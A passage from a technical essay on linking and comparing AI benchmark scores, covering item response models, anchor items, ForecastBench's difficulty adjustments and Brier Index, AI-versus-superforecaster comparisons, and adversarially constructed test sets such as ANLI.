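These percentages leave out the anchors. If all the anchors were sound, the flagged items would make up about 36% of one benchmark and 24% of the other. The shift changed the chance of success on a flagged item by roughly 38 percentage points. Swahili had the most flagged items on Global MMLU and tied with Telugu on MGSM. The instability was concentrated in particular items. One MGSM item's rank varied by about 3 places out of 250 across languages, while another's varied by about 92.

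A tester who translated a benchmark and treated every item as an anchor would therefore get a poor link. Dhar and colleagues' own anchors are also open to doubt, because they selected items whose ranks stayed steady in the same data, and an item can keep its rank while its difficulty shifts. They tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, so the pattern may differ for the largest models.

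Their results also support using the Rasch model to link versions. On MGSM, agreement between languages on the order of item difficulties was 0.54, where 1 means an identical order, but agreement on discrimination in the two-parameter model was only 0.19. They also used each item response model to pick the most informative half of the items in one language, then compared the evaluated models' scores on that half with their scores on the full set in another language. For Global MMLU, the rank correlation was 0.88 with the Rasch model, 0.78 with the two-parameter model and 0.73 with a model that also estimates guessing. Picking items by average accuracy did as well as the Rasch model, so the Rasch model's advantage seems to come from leaving out unstable parameters.

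Testing single items for differences between model families is much harder, because each family has so few models. In the example with success rates of 70% and 40%, the 1.25-logit difference would have a standard error of about 1.2 with six models per family. The tester can instead pool items of one kind, such as all questions that involve reading a chart. With 25 otherwise unrelated items, the standard error of the average difference would fall to about 0.24, so an average difference of 1.25 logits would be clear.

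A flagged item shouldn't serve as an anchor, but it may still belong in the test. If the cause is a bad translation or an ambiguous question, the tester should repair or remove the item. If one model family is worse at reading charts and chart reading is part of the skill under test, removing the chart items would hide a real weakness.

### Whether there are enough models

Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with three common item response models and four ways of fitting them: marginal maximum likelihood, Markov chain Monte Carlo, variational inference and a neural network. A tester evaluating a dozen models on thousands of items may have no safe choice, because the methods that can handle that many items can be unreliable with so few models.

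The number of models needed depends on how many parameters the tester estimates. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) fitted two item response models to results from 15 AI models. The Rasch model converged and ranked the AI models in the same order as their plain scores. The two-parameter model failed to converge after 333 iterations, and its ability estimates ranged from −15.9 to 11.1 logits. On a real logit scale, a model at the top of that range would practically never fail an item that a model at the bottom had any chance of solving. The paper cites a guideline of at least 200 test takers for stable two-parameter estimates.

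Counting models can overstate the evidence when many of them are related. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 entries from a public leaderboard, which covered 869 distinct models and only 50 combinations of base model family and size. This overlap matters less for estimating item difficulties when there are 1,000 entries, but a panel of twelve fine-tuned versions of one model is closer to one test taker than to twelve.

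Before fitting anything, the tester can check whether the results contain enough information. Sun and colleagues calculate 4p(1 − p) for each item, where p is its success rate. The value is 1 when half the answers are right and 0 when all or none are. They require an average of at least 0.3 across items, and the same across models. If every item had the same success rate, that rate would have to be between about 8% and 92%. They also set a limit of 0.3 on how often results may contradict the overall order of the models or of the items.

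The next check is to leave out one developer at a time. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* does this for 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, with 122 models from 17 developers. It uses simple item statistics, such as the share of models that solve an item (its success rate), rather than an item response model. Success rates recalculated without each developer had an average correlation of 0.9988 with the original ones. Even without OpenAI's 21 models, the correlation was 0.9936 for success rates and 0.9882 for discrimination.

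So no single developer determined which items looked hard. But every one of these comparisons still had at least 95 models, and a high correlation can hide a shift that affects all items equally. For a link, it is more useful to recalculate the difference in difficulty between the two sets each time. Suppose the full estimate is 0.44 logits, as in the spring and autumn example, and the panel has four developers:

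| Developer left out | Estimated difference in difficulty |
|---|---|
| First | 0.38 |
| Second | 0.42 |
| Third | 0.35 |
| Fourth | 0.61 |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* turns such results into a rough standard error by multiplying their standard deviation by (D − 1)/√D, where D is the number of developers. With four developers, that gives 0.117 × 3/2, or about 0.18 logits. The fourth developer's models have the most influence, and the tester should find out why before using the link.

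If the panel is too small, the best remedy is to add models from other families. Recording probabilities can also help. In simulations in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, adding 50 models with recorded probabilities to 100 models with right-or-wrong results improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 models with right-or-wrong results. The simulations assumed that both kinds of result measure the same thing, but the comparison of the two leaderboards gives reason to doubt this. Probabilities are also unavailable for many closed models.

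Otherwise the tester has to make weaker claims. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) calculated the uncertainty in the abilities of 12 models on a standard leaderboard and could statistically distinguish only a small fraction of the pairs. When so few pairs can be distinguished, it is better to report groups of similar models than a ranking from 1 to 12.

Item estimates can also become less useful as models improve. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and notes that methods based on earlier models' answers may lose their advantage over random sampling when new models are much stronger. Testers should therefore recalibrate the anchors from time to time, even if none has leaked.

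### Error along a chain of links

If a test changes every month, comparing scores a year apart requires a chain of twelve links. If each link has an independent standard error of 0.1 logits, the standard error of the chain is 0.1 × √12, or 0.35 logits. With 12 models and 20 anchors, the standard error is 0.18 logits per link and 0.62 logits after twelve links, which is about 15 percentage points for a model that scores 50%.

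Errors in the same direction grow faster because they never cancel. If leaks add 0.05 logits to every monthly link, the total after a year is 0.6 logits, although no single link looks wrong. Errors in the slope multiply, so a slope that is 3% too large each month makes the gaps between models 43% too large after twelve months.

Jewsbury and colleagues avoid the chain by linking each period directly to one reference period. They tested this on four quarters of Duolingo data, with the third quarter as the reference:

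1. They calibrated each quarter separately. The result is a large collection of plausible values for each item's difficulty and discrimination, which shows how uncertain the estimates are.
2. They linked each of the other quarters to the reference through shared items, and repeated the calculation for 200 sets of plausible values. The variation among the 200 links becomes part of the uncertainty in every converted item.
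3. They combined each item's estimates from the different quarters and gave more weight to the precise ones.
4. They corrected for repeated use of the same starting information. Each calibration begins with a prediction of an item's difficulty from its features, so combining four quarters would count such predictions four times. They removed the four predictions and put back a single combined one.

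The new method's difficulty estimates were close to those from one large analysis of all the data, with a correlation of 0.998, but the method understated their uncertainty by about 6% to 9%. Each update needs only the new quarter's data, so the work per update doesn't grow with the length of the record.

AI testers can copy the direct links more easily than the rest of the method. Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test takers per quarter, and the method assumes that different people take the test each time. A frozen reference model that takes every set breaks this assumption, and combining the periods would count some of its answers more than once. But direct links require the current set to share items with the reference set, which conflicts with the advice to retire anchors after two sets so that they don't leak.

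A reasonable compromise is to link each month to the last with rotating anchors, and to reserve a separate group of secret anchors for a direct link once a year. Suppose the chain gives a total shift of 1.5 logits, with a standard error of 0.35, and the direct link gives 0.7, with a standard error of 0.1. The difference of 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.36, so it is larger than chance would usually produce. The tester should then correct the trend with the direct link, provided the secret anchors pass their own checks. A difference of 0.5 would not be clear evidence of a problem.

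### Whether one ability scale is enough

Every link so far assumes that models differ along a single scale. Critics can fairly object that a model may be excellent at mathematics but poor at recalling facts. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* found four main dimensions in models' results on MMLU-Pro. GPT-5 and human reviewers interpreted them as multi-step quantitative reasoning, recall of specialist facts, conceptual understanding, and judgment about cases. Items from the same subject could depend on quite different dimensions.

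A single number can still be useful as an average over a fixed mix of skills, but it fails when the mix changes. Suppose model X has an ability of 2 in reasoning and 0 in recall, model Y has an ability of 1 in both, and every item has a difficulty of 0.

| Mix of items | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| 50% reasoning, 50% recall | 69% | 73% |
| 70% reasoning, 30% recall | 77% | 73% |

The models swap ranks, although no item has become harder or easier. No single conversion can link these two sets, because it would have to reverse the order of the models' scores.

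A multidimensional model gives each AI model several abilities. With two skills, the formula might be:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a₁ × reasoning + a₂ × recall − d)))

Here a₁ and a₂ describe how much the item depends on each skill, and d sets its overall difficulty. If the tester can estimate these values well, the model can predict how X and Y would do on any mix of the two skills, which solves the problem in the table. In *Growing Pains*, Habba and colleagues used several abilities per AI model and got accurate predictions, though they used hundreds of AI models.

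The formula lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognizing a person by voice when the picture is unclear. Many tasks don't work this way. An agent that can't understand the request will fail however well it writes code.

More dimensions also require more data. Fifteen evaluated models were too few for the two-parameter model, and a model with two skills has three parameters per item. Separate calibrations may also divide the skills differently. One could produce separate scales for reasoning and recall, while the other produces one scale for overall level and one for the balance between the two skills. The link then has to match the directions of the scales as well as their units and zero points.

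More data can't solve some problems. If the new set includes items that test a skill no anchor requires, the anchors provide no information about how hard those items are. Statistics also can't determine how much reasoning should count relative to recall, so an overall ranking depends on the weights someone chooses.

An extra dimension may not be a skill. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* also analyzed a test of simple deduction that asked which animal another animal fears. The items fell into three clusters that largely followed the correct answer. In one cluster every answer was "sheep", and in another almost every answer was "wolf". Models apparently differed in which animal they tended to name. A multidimensional model would fit this pattern well, but we would learn little about deduction from it.

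Even with one dimension, an ability estimate depends on the statistical model used. *Position* (2025) points out that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if their mistakes fall on items with different discrimination. This can't happen in the Rasch model if both take the same items, because the estimate then depends only on the number of correct answers. A tester who uses a more complex model should also publish the percentage of correct answers.

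Most testers can check the link by calculating it separately for each main topic. With 12 models per set and 25 anchors of middling difficulty per topic, each topic's shift has a standard error of about 0.16 logits, and the difference between two shifts has a standard error of about 0.23. If programming has shifted by 1 logit and mathematics by 0.2, the tester should report two scales. If the shifts are close, one scale is probably good enough for sets with that mix of topics.

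### Acceptance checklist

The limits below are rules of thumb, and the tester should fix them before seeing the new scores.

| Check | Accept the link if | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor plot | The anchors follow one straight line, and the mean and median shifts roughly agree | Remove outliers by the rule set in advance, and publish the link with and without them |
| Reference model | It gives about the same change in difficulty as the anchors, and its score on the old set is unchanged | Look for a general leak or a change in scoring |
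| Information | The average of 4p(1 − p) is at least 0.3 across items and across models | Replace items that nearly every model passes or fails, or choose a wider range of models |
| Developers | Leaving out any one developer doesn't change the conclusion | Add models from other families, or widen the margin of error |
| Topics | Separate links for the main topics agree within their errors | Report one scale per topic |
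| Chain | A direct link to the reference set agrees with the chain | Correct the trend with the direct link |
| Size of the claim | The reported difference exceeds the combined error of the scores and the link | Report that the data don't separate the models |

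## Scoring models that answered different questions

A forecasting question no longer tests forecasting once the outcome is public. If a model was trained after a central bank's March meeting, its training data may include the rate decision, and a model with a search tool can look it up. Last year's questions therefore can't serve as anchor items for next year's models, and the tester has to estimate each question's difficulty another way.

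A partial solution is to use only models whose training ended before the outcomes occurred. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, did this with 400 questions from autumn 2025 and filtered the models' web searches by date. In the batch that Murphy audited, a second AI model flagged 1.5% of the search results that had passed the filter because they seemed to contain information from after the filter's cutoff date. Of the 76 questions with web searches, 14 had at least one flagged result. The method also stops working for each batch of questions once developers release models trained on more recent data.

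The alternative is to ask about events that haven't happened yet. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes this as the ideal method, although scoring can take months.

### How ForecastBench works

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, built a benchmark that consists entirely of questions about the future. A program adds new questions to a bank every night, draws a set every two weeks and scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known. In *How well can large language models predict the future?* (2025), Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger describe the current format, with 250 questions of each of two kinds per round:

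- **Market questions** come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030.
- **Dataset questions** come from templates that a program fills with data series, such as stock prices or counts of riots. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each one, for dates from a week to ten years ahead.

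The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, also collected forecasts from superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. They answered 200 questions in a single round in July 2024, and every later comparison between AI and superforecasters on the benchmark depends on that round.

The *Brier score* of a forecast is (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

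### Why plain averages fail

Even a forecaster who knows the exact probability p of every event will on average score p(1 − p) rather than zero. That is 0.25 for events with a 50% chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. A mediocre forecaster who answers 20% for every 5% event would average 0.07, and would look far better than a perfect forecaster who was given only 50% events.

Murphy compared 12 configurations of forecasting systems on the same 400 questions, with five runs each. Differences between questions accounted for 62.2% of the variation in scores, and differences between configurations accounted for 2.7%. The configurations' share would probably be higher for a more varied group of models, but the choice of questions could still easily affect scores much more than the difference between two good forecasters.

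In one of Murphy's comparisons, Murphy's own system scored 73.3 over two batches of questions (higher is better), while xAI's Grok 4.20 scored 70.5 on the first batch alone. Murphy's system scored 71.9 on that first batch, so half of its apparent 2.8-point lead came from the second batch being easier for it. The remaining 1.4 points were well within what chance could produce.

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores. According to Bastani and colleagues, this stopped working once forecasters predicted different questions. The benchmark now adjusts for difficulty, using a different method for each of its two kinds of question.

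### Estimating forecaster and question effects together

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a *two-way fixed effects* model:

score = overall average + forecaster effect + question effect + leftover

The forecaster effect describes how much better or worse than average someone is, and the question effect describes how hard the question was. The idea is close to the Rasch model, but the effects add up directly in Brier points instead of in logits. An invented example with two rounds shows how it works:

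| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 0.10 | did not take part |
| Older model | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Newer model | did not take part | 0.09 |

The newer model has a better raw score than the humans. But the older model's score improved by 0.03 in the second round even though the model hadn't changed, so that round was apparently 0.03 easier. On the first round, the newer model would have scored about 0.12, which is worse than the humans' 0.10.

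With hundreds of forecasters, a computer finds the effects by repeating two steps until the estimates barely change. It first subtracts the current forecaster effects from the scores and averages what remains for each question, which gives the question effects. It then subtracts those from the original scores and averages what remains for each forecaster, which gives new forecaster effects.

The older model in the example works like a frozen reference model, but a frozen model's knowledge gets older every month, so it may forecast worse even when the questions stay equally hard. Suppose outdated knowledge worsened the older model's score by 0.02 in the second round. The round was then 0.05 easier, not 0.03, and the newer model's adjusted score should be 0.14. A tester who ignores this will overestimate both the difficulty of the new questions and the skill of the new models. ForecastBench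 stops using a model to estimate difficulty once more than a year has passed since the end of its training data, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis posted on a forum.

The comparison also requires a chain of shared questions connecting the forecasters being compared. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, answered none of the same questions as the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues describe their relative performance as "fully extrapolated through intermediate models". Each step in the chain adds error, as it does with linked test sets.

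Adding the effects in Brier points is also a rough approximation, because it requires a good forecaster's lead to be the same on every question. On questions where everyone is close to the right answer, all the scores are near zero and nobody can lead by much. A forecaster who mostly got such questions will look closer to average than they are.

### Subtracting the market's error

For market questions, the benchmark can use the crowd's forecast as a common reference:

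adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − market's Brier score

Suppose the market price is 80% and a forecaster answers 90%. If the event happens, the forecaster scores 0.01 and the market 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.03. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.81 and 0.64, and the adjusted score is +0.17. A negative average means the forecaster beat the market.

The calculation requires neither shared questions between forecasters nor a chain of models. It doesn't change the order of forecasters who answered the same questions, because it subtracts the same amount from each of their scores. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) confirmed this on 25 ForecastBench rounds.

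Scoring forecasters relative to the market requires the market to forecast equally well in every period. If markets became 0.005 more accurate on equally hard questions between 2024 and 2026, a forecaster of unchanged skill would look 0.005 worse. Markets could become more accurate just because more traders join or because some start using AI.

The adjustment also assumes that a forecaster's error rises one for one with the market's. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that when the market's error on a question was higher by 0.1, the average forecaster's was higher by only about 0.067. Subtracting the market's full error therefore overcorrects, and favours forecasters who got questions on which the market did badly. The superforecasters were among them, since the market's average error was 0.100 on their questions and 0.077 on the whole pool. At the rate Dominus found,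 getting the superforecasters' questions instead of the whole pool would lower an average forecaster's adjusted error by about 0.008.

Superforecasters are better than average, though, and Dominus found that strong forecasters' results depend less on the type of question. After reweighting the questions by how close their prices were to 50%, Dominus estimated that the superforecasters' adjusted score would move only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. A small advantage may remain because reweighting by price can't correct for surprising outcomes, which worsen confident markets' scores most.

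The institute tested its difficulty adjustment in a simulation where the true ranking of forecasters was known. It gave the forecasters different questions, scored them in four ways and compared each resulting ranking with the true one. Dominus reports these rank correlations:

| Scoring rule | Correlation with the true ranking |
|---|---|
| Difficulty-adjusted Brier score | 0.91 |
| Peer score, which compares each forecast with other people's forecasts on the same question | 0.81 |
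| Absolute Brier skill score, which measures improvement on a reference forecast | 0.78 |
| Plain Brier score | 0.64 |

Some of the simulated scenarios deliberately gave forecasters questions that were harder or easier for them than for the market, which is a fair test of the method's weak point. But a rank correlation of 0.91 doesn't show that the gaps between forecasters are the right size, and a claim that AI has caught up with humans depends on the size of the gap between the two.

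### An index that moved while the forecasts stood still

In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026), Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds introduced the Brier Index, which ForecastBench adopted as its main metric in March 2026:

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √Brier score)

On the index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The index ranks forecasters on any given day exactly as the Brier score does, but it changes the shape of a trend over time. The institute extended a straight trend line to estimate when AI would match superforecasters, and switching to the index by itself moved that date from March to May 2027.

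A harder problem comes from the difficulty adjustment. An adjusted score can be negative, and a negative number has no square root, so the benchmark first adds a constant, C:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the average difficulty of all the questions in the pool, which for market questions means the market's average Brier score. With this choice, a forecaster who always answers 50% on the whole pool still scores 50. But the pool changes as more questions resolve, which changes C and therefore everyone's index.

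The superforecasters' market score shows how much this matters:

1. On their 57 resolved market questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market 0.1003. The adjusted score is −0.0173.
2. In April 2026, C was about 0.0561. The sum is 0.0388, its square root is 0.197, and the index is 80.3.
3. In August 2026, C was 0.0769. The sum is 0.0596, its square root is 0.244, and the index is 75.6.

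The superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points in four months, although they made no new forecasts. The table gives the same conversion for other adjusted scores. One belongs to a system that the company Cassi AI submitted in May, so the system's April figure is hypothetical.

| | Adjusted score | Index with April's C | Index with August's C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's May 2026 system | −0.0220 | 81.5 | 76.6 |
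| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 0 | 76.3 | 72.3 |
| Market price that forecasters saw, ten days older | +0.0076 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

When both are scored on the same day's scale, Cassi leads the superforecasters by 1.0 point, but comparing the superforecasters' April index with Cassi's August index would put the humans ahead by 3.7. The gaps between scores shrank along with the levels. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price fell from 4.0 index points to 3.3, although it was unchanged in Brier points.

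Most of this account comes from Dominus, but other sources support parts of it. Murphy gives the same formula and reproduces a leaderboard from 20 April with the superforecasters at 80.3, based on 56 market questions. One more question has resolved since, which changes the adjusted score slightly. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, published the same month, also gives 80.3. The August index and the value of −0.0173 come only from Dominus, but Dominus calculated the August value of C in two ways and got almost the same result, 0.0769 from the institute's published file of question difficulties and 0.0768 by working backwards from the leaderboard.

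The superforecasters' overall adjusted Brier score changed similarly between the institute's own posts, from 0.081 in October 2025 (Bastani and colleagues) to 0.086 in March 2026 (Kučinskas and colleagues). Some of that change may come from long-range questions that resolved in between, but the forecasts were again from 2024.

A maintainer can prevent the problem by fixing C at its value on a chosen date, but then always answering 50% would no longer score exactly 50. Dominus recommends quoting the adjusted score instead, which is harder to read but doesn't depend on the rest of the pool. Anyone working from old leaderboards should also check the units, because the leaderboard file switched from Brier scores to the index on 4 March 2026 without changing its column names.

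### Has AI caught up with the superforecasters?

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value for the overall comparison was 0.41 for Cassi's system, which led the group, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The institute named Cassi's system as the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

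A high p-value means the data don't rule out equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy is equal. Dominus gives wide 95% intervals for the adjusted scores on market questions, from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters and from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi. These intervals imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the difference of 0.0047. The difference would be significant only if it were around five times larger, or if each side had roughly 25 times as many resolved questions.

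Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the Forecasting Research Institute was comparing improving AI systems with human results from 2024. In April the company had already said that the comparison was extrapolated, not head-to-head. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells forecasts by superforecasters. Its objection is sound, though, and the institute lists the same weakness among its own caveats. The institute warns that the extrapolation "grows less reliable over time" and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

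The objection applies differently to dataset questions and market questions. On dataset questions, scores are compared through a chain of models that gets longer every year. Market questions don't need a chain, so the comparison depends entirely on whether the markets of 2026 are as accurate as those of 2024. Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, while its own teams discuss and revise theirs. This limits what we can conclude from the result about human forecasting in general, and better scoring can't fix it.

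Part of a model's score can also come from the market price itself. Forecasters on the main leaderboard are given a price from ten days before the deadline. Bastani and colleagues found a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and these prices. ForecastBench also runs its own baseline models with and without the price, and Dominus calculates that including it typically adds about 16 index points. Models tested with and without the price have effectively taken different tests, and no adjustment for question difficulty corrects for that.

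Vaticinus Research used a statistical model to combine forecasts with the price, then estimated how much this improved on the price alone. For leading AI models, the gain was about 0.001 on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to putting 0.1% more probability on what happened. For the superforecasters it was about 0.09, or 9% more. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems, and the human figure comes from a single round. Most of the AI models tested were general-purpose. Systems with their own research tools, such as Cassi's, did somewhat better, though the evidence for that was fragile.

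The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would give humans and current models the same questions. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July post as the evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters on ForecastBench, so the comparison still seems to rest on the 2024 forecasts.

Metaculus avoids the extrapolation by having professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems each season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best AI systems against a team of ten professionals, where zero is a tie and negative numbers mean that the humans won:

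| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Readers can interpret each row without estimating question difficulty. Comparing seasons takes more care, because a season full of near-certain questions would shrink the gap between any two teams, and the professionals may improve or change. The jump between 2025 and 2026 is probably too large for these effects to explain. The change from spring to summer 2026 was well within chance (p = 0.784). Paying a human panel every season is the more dependable design for testers who can afford it.

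### Predicting difficulty from the item itself

Both of ForecastBench's adjustments use results from other forecasters or from the market. A tester with a completely new set and no results can still learn something about the items' difficulty from their content.

A forecasting question's market price and data source are simple signs of its difficulty. If a market is well calibrated, its expected Brier score on a question with price p is p(1 − p), so a question priced at 50% is hard and one priced at 95% is easy. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have prices within five points of 0% or 100%. In Murphy's tests, every method did about as well as chance on stock prices, while questions about armed conflict and Wikipedia records were easy because one answer was nearly always right. Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each source, which also keeps difficulty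 more even across rounds.

Other tests need a more general method. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* trains a model to predict an item's difficulty from its text, using items whose difficulty is already known from many AI models' results. The predicted difficulty then replaces the calibrated one in the Rasch formula, so a new item doesn't have to be tried on other models first.

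*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* replaces the single difficulty value with a profile of levels on 18 rubrics, each for one demand, such as reasoning or a kind of knowledge. A language model assigns each item its levels. Another program, trained on an AI model's past results, uses these levels to predict the model's chance of success on new items. Its predictions were better than those from methods that learn directly from the items' text, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. This matters here because a regenerated set may contain kinds of item that the old one didn't.

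A language model can also compare two exam forms directly. The tester shows it pairs of items, one from each form, and asks which is harder. If it picks the autumn item 60% of the time, the estimated difference in difficulty is ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41. This number is not yet in the test's logits, because a more consistent judge would pick the harder item more often and produce a larger number from the same two forms. The tester needs items of known difficulty to convert it. An AI judge may also be as unreliable as human experts often are, or it may pick the items that are harder for people when the test is for models.

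If errors in predicted item difficulty are independent, they mostly average out over a large set. Suppose item difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and the predictions correlate with them at 0.7. A typical prediction is then off by about 1.1 logits, but the average over 200 items is off by only about 0.08.

The larger danger is an error that all the items share. Predictions stay close to the average difficulty of the training items, and with a correlation of 0.7 they capture about half of the variation. If the autumn set is 0.44 logits harder for the same mixture of reasons, some detectable by the predictor and some not, the predicted difference will be only about 0.22 logits. Model B from the earlier example would then get an ability of 1.07 instead of 1.29, and a projected spring score of 74% instead of 78%. Adding more items won't reduce this error, and a new generator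 can make it worse, because it may add a source of difficulty that was absent from the training items.

A tester should therefore check the predictor on whole sets, not on randomly chosen items from sets it has already seen. With six past sets that already have a reliable link, the tester can train on five, predict the average difficulty of the sixth, and repeat this for each set in turn. If the predictions are typically off by 0.3 logits, that is the margin of error for a new set. For a model scoring near 50%, that is about seven percentage points, which is too much for most comparisons between leading models. Running even a few old models on the new set would usually reduce the error, and this is often possible outside forecasting.

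## Comparing models on sets written to defeat one of them

Rerunning old models on a new set measures the set's difficulty only if the set is equally fair to all of them. A set written to defeat one model, called its *adversary model*, is unfair to that model and possibly to related models. A different test design can fix this, but more items or a better estimate of difficulty can't.

### How Dynabench collected items

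On Dynabench, the platform that Kiela and colleagues built, a round of collection works like this:

1. The organisers put one or more strong models online as adversaries.
2. A writer enters an item with its correct answer. The model responds immediately, and the site shows the probability it gave to each answer, so the writer can see how close the attempt came.
3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the writer's answer is right.
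4. The organisers train a stronger model, usually on the new items too, and make it the adversary for the next round.

The best-documented example, slightly older than the platform, is a three-round test usually called ANLI, described in *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019). It covers natural language inference, in which the model reads a short passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Writers received a passage and one of these three labels, and tried to write a statement with that label that the model would misjudge. Two other people checked each statement that fooled the model, and a third settled disagreements.

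| Round | Adversary | Passages | Statements that fooled the model and passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-Large | Wikipedia | 18.3% |
| 2 | Several RoBERTa models | Wikipedia | 8.1% |
| 3 | Several RoBERTa models with more training | Mixed sources | 8.6% (6.9% for Wikipedia passages) |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019, small by current standards. Nie and colleagues consider the falling rates a useful measure of progress as long as the writers' skill and the difficulty of the passages stay the same. But the rates also depend on how many tries writers get per passage, and that limit rose from five in the first round to ten afterwards. Suppose a model can't be fooled on half of the passages, and each try on the other half has a 50% chance of fooling it. With a limit of five tries, about 14% of all statements would fool the model. With a limit of ten, about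 8% would, because writers would spend twice as many tries on the passages where it can't be fooled. The drop from the second round to the third on Wikipedia passages is better evidence of improvement, since the limit stayed at ten.

Dynabench grew quickly at first. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports 24 tasks, 38 rounds of collection and about 559,000 items. Facebook then passed the platform to an engineering consortium, MLCommons, which set up a working group to develop it and later combined it with a project on data quality. The goals on MLCommons' *Data-centric ML* page include three new tasks a year and sustainable funding. Some users wanted only the leaderboard. The BabyLM Challenge, a contest for language models trained on small amounts of text, used Dynabench because it could keep accepting models after the contest ended, according to *Findings of the BabyLM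 Challenge* (2025).

### Why a score on such a set is not an error rate

The percentages in the ANLI table are shares of all the statements the writers tried, but the finished test sets contain only statements that the adversary got wrong. A model's score on one of these sets mostly shows how much its mistakes overlap with the adversary's.

Suppose writers produce 10,000 valid items and keep the 1,000 that model A fails.

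| Model | Errors on all 10,000 items | Errors on the 1,000 that A failed | Score on all items | Score on A's set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 90% | 0% |
| B | 1,000 | 600 | 90% | 40% |
| C | 1,500 | 400 | 85% | 60% |

B gains 40 points on A from the selection alone. C, the weakest of the three, comes first because it makes different mistakes from A.

A might not score zero if the tester ran it again. Many models' answers vary between runs, so some of the 1,000 failures may be on items that A usually gets right. If the tester counts A's original failures but runs B fresh, B gets an unfair advantage even if the two models are identical, so A needs a fresh run too.

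The ranking reversed in ANLI. Nie and colleagues trained a BERT model and a RoBERTa model on the standard datasets SNLI and MNLI, then tested both on all three rounds. The BERT model was the adversary in round 1. The RoBERTa model was never an adversary, but the adversaries in rounds 2 and 3 were RoBERTa models with additional training.

| Test set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (not adversarial) | 86.7% | 90.8% |
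| Round 1, written against BERT | 0.0% | 47.6% |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa models | 28.9% | 25.4% |
| Round 3, written against RoBERTa models | 28.8% | 22.1% |

RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on MNLI and much higher in round 1, but lower in rounds 2 and 3, which were written to defeat models related to it. With 1,000 items, the 3.5-point gap in round 2 could be due to chance, but the 6.7-point gap in round 3 is well beyond what chance would likely produce. Picking labels at random would have scored about 33%, which is higher than either model's score in rounds 2 and 3.

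### Eighteen adversaries on the same data

Having people write a new set against every model is expensive. Kiela and colleagues put the cost of an ANLI item at about a dollar, against 50 to 64 cents for items in the two standard datasets. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) avoided this cost with *adversarial filtering*, which removes the items that are easy for an adversary from an existing set. Since this requires no new writing, they could repeat the process with 18 adversaries on four datasets: MNLI, SNLI, and two sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA.

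Their filter is a version of an algorithm called AFLite:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data, then record its internal representation of each item, which is a long list of numbers.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of the training data. They see only these numbers, not the text.
3. Remove every test item that more than a set share of the classifiers get right.
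4. Repeat with the remaining items until a round removes very few.

They then trained all 18 models separately and tested each of them on every filtered set, averaging over several training and filtering runs.

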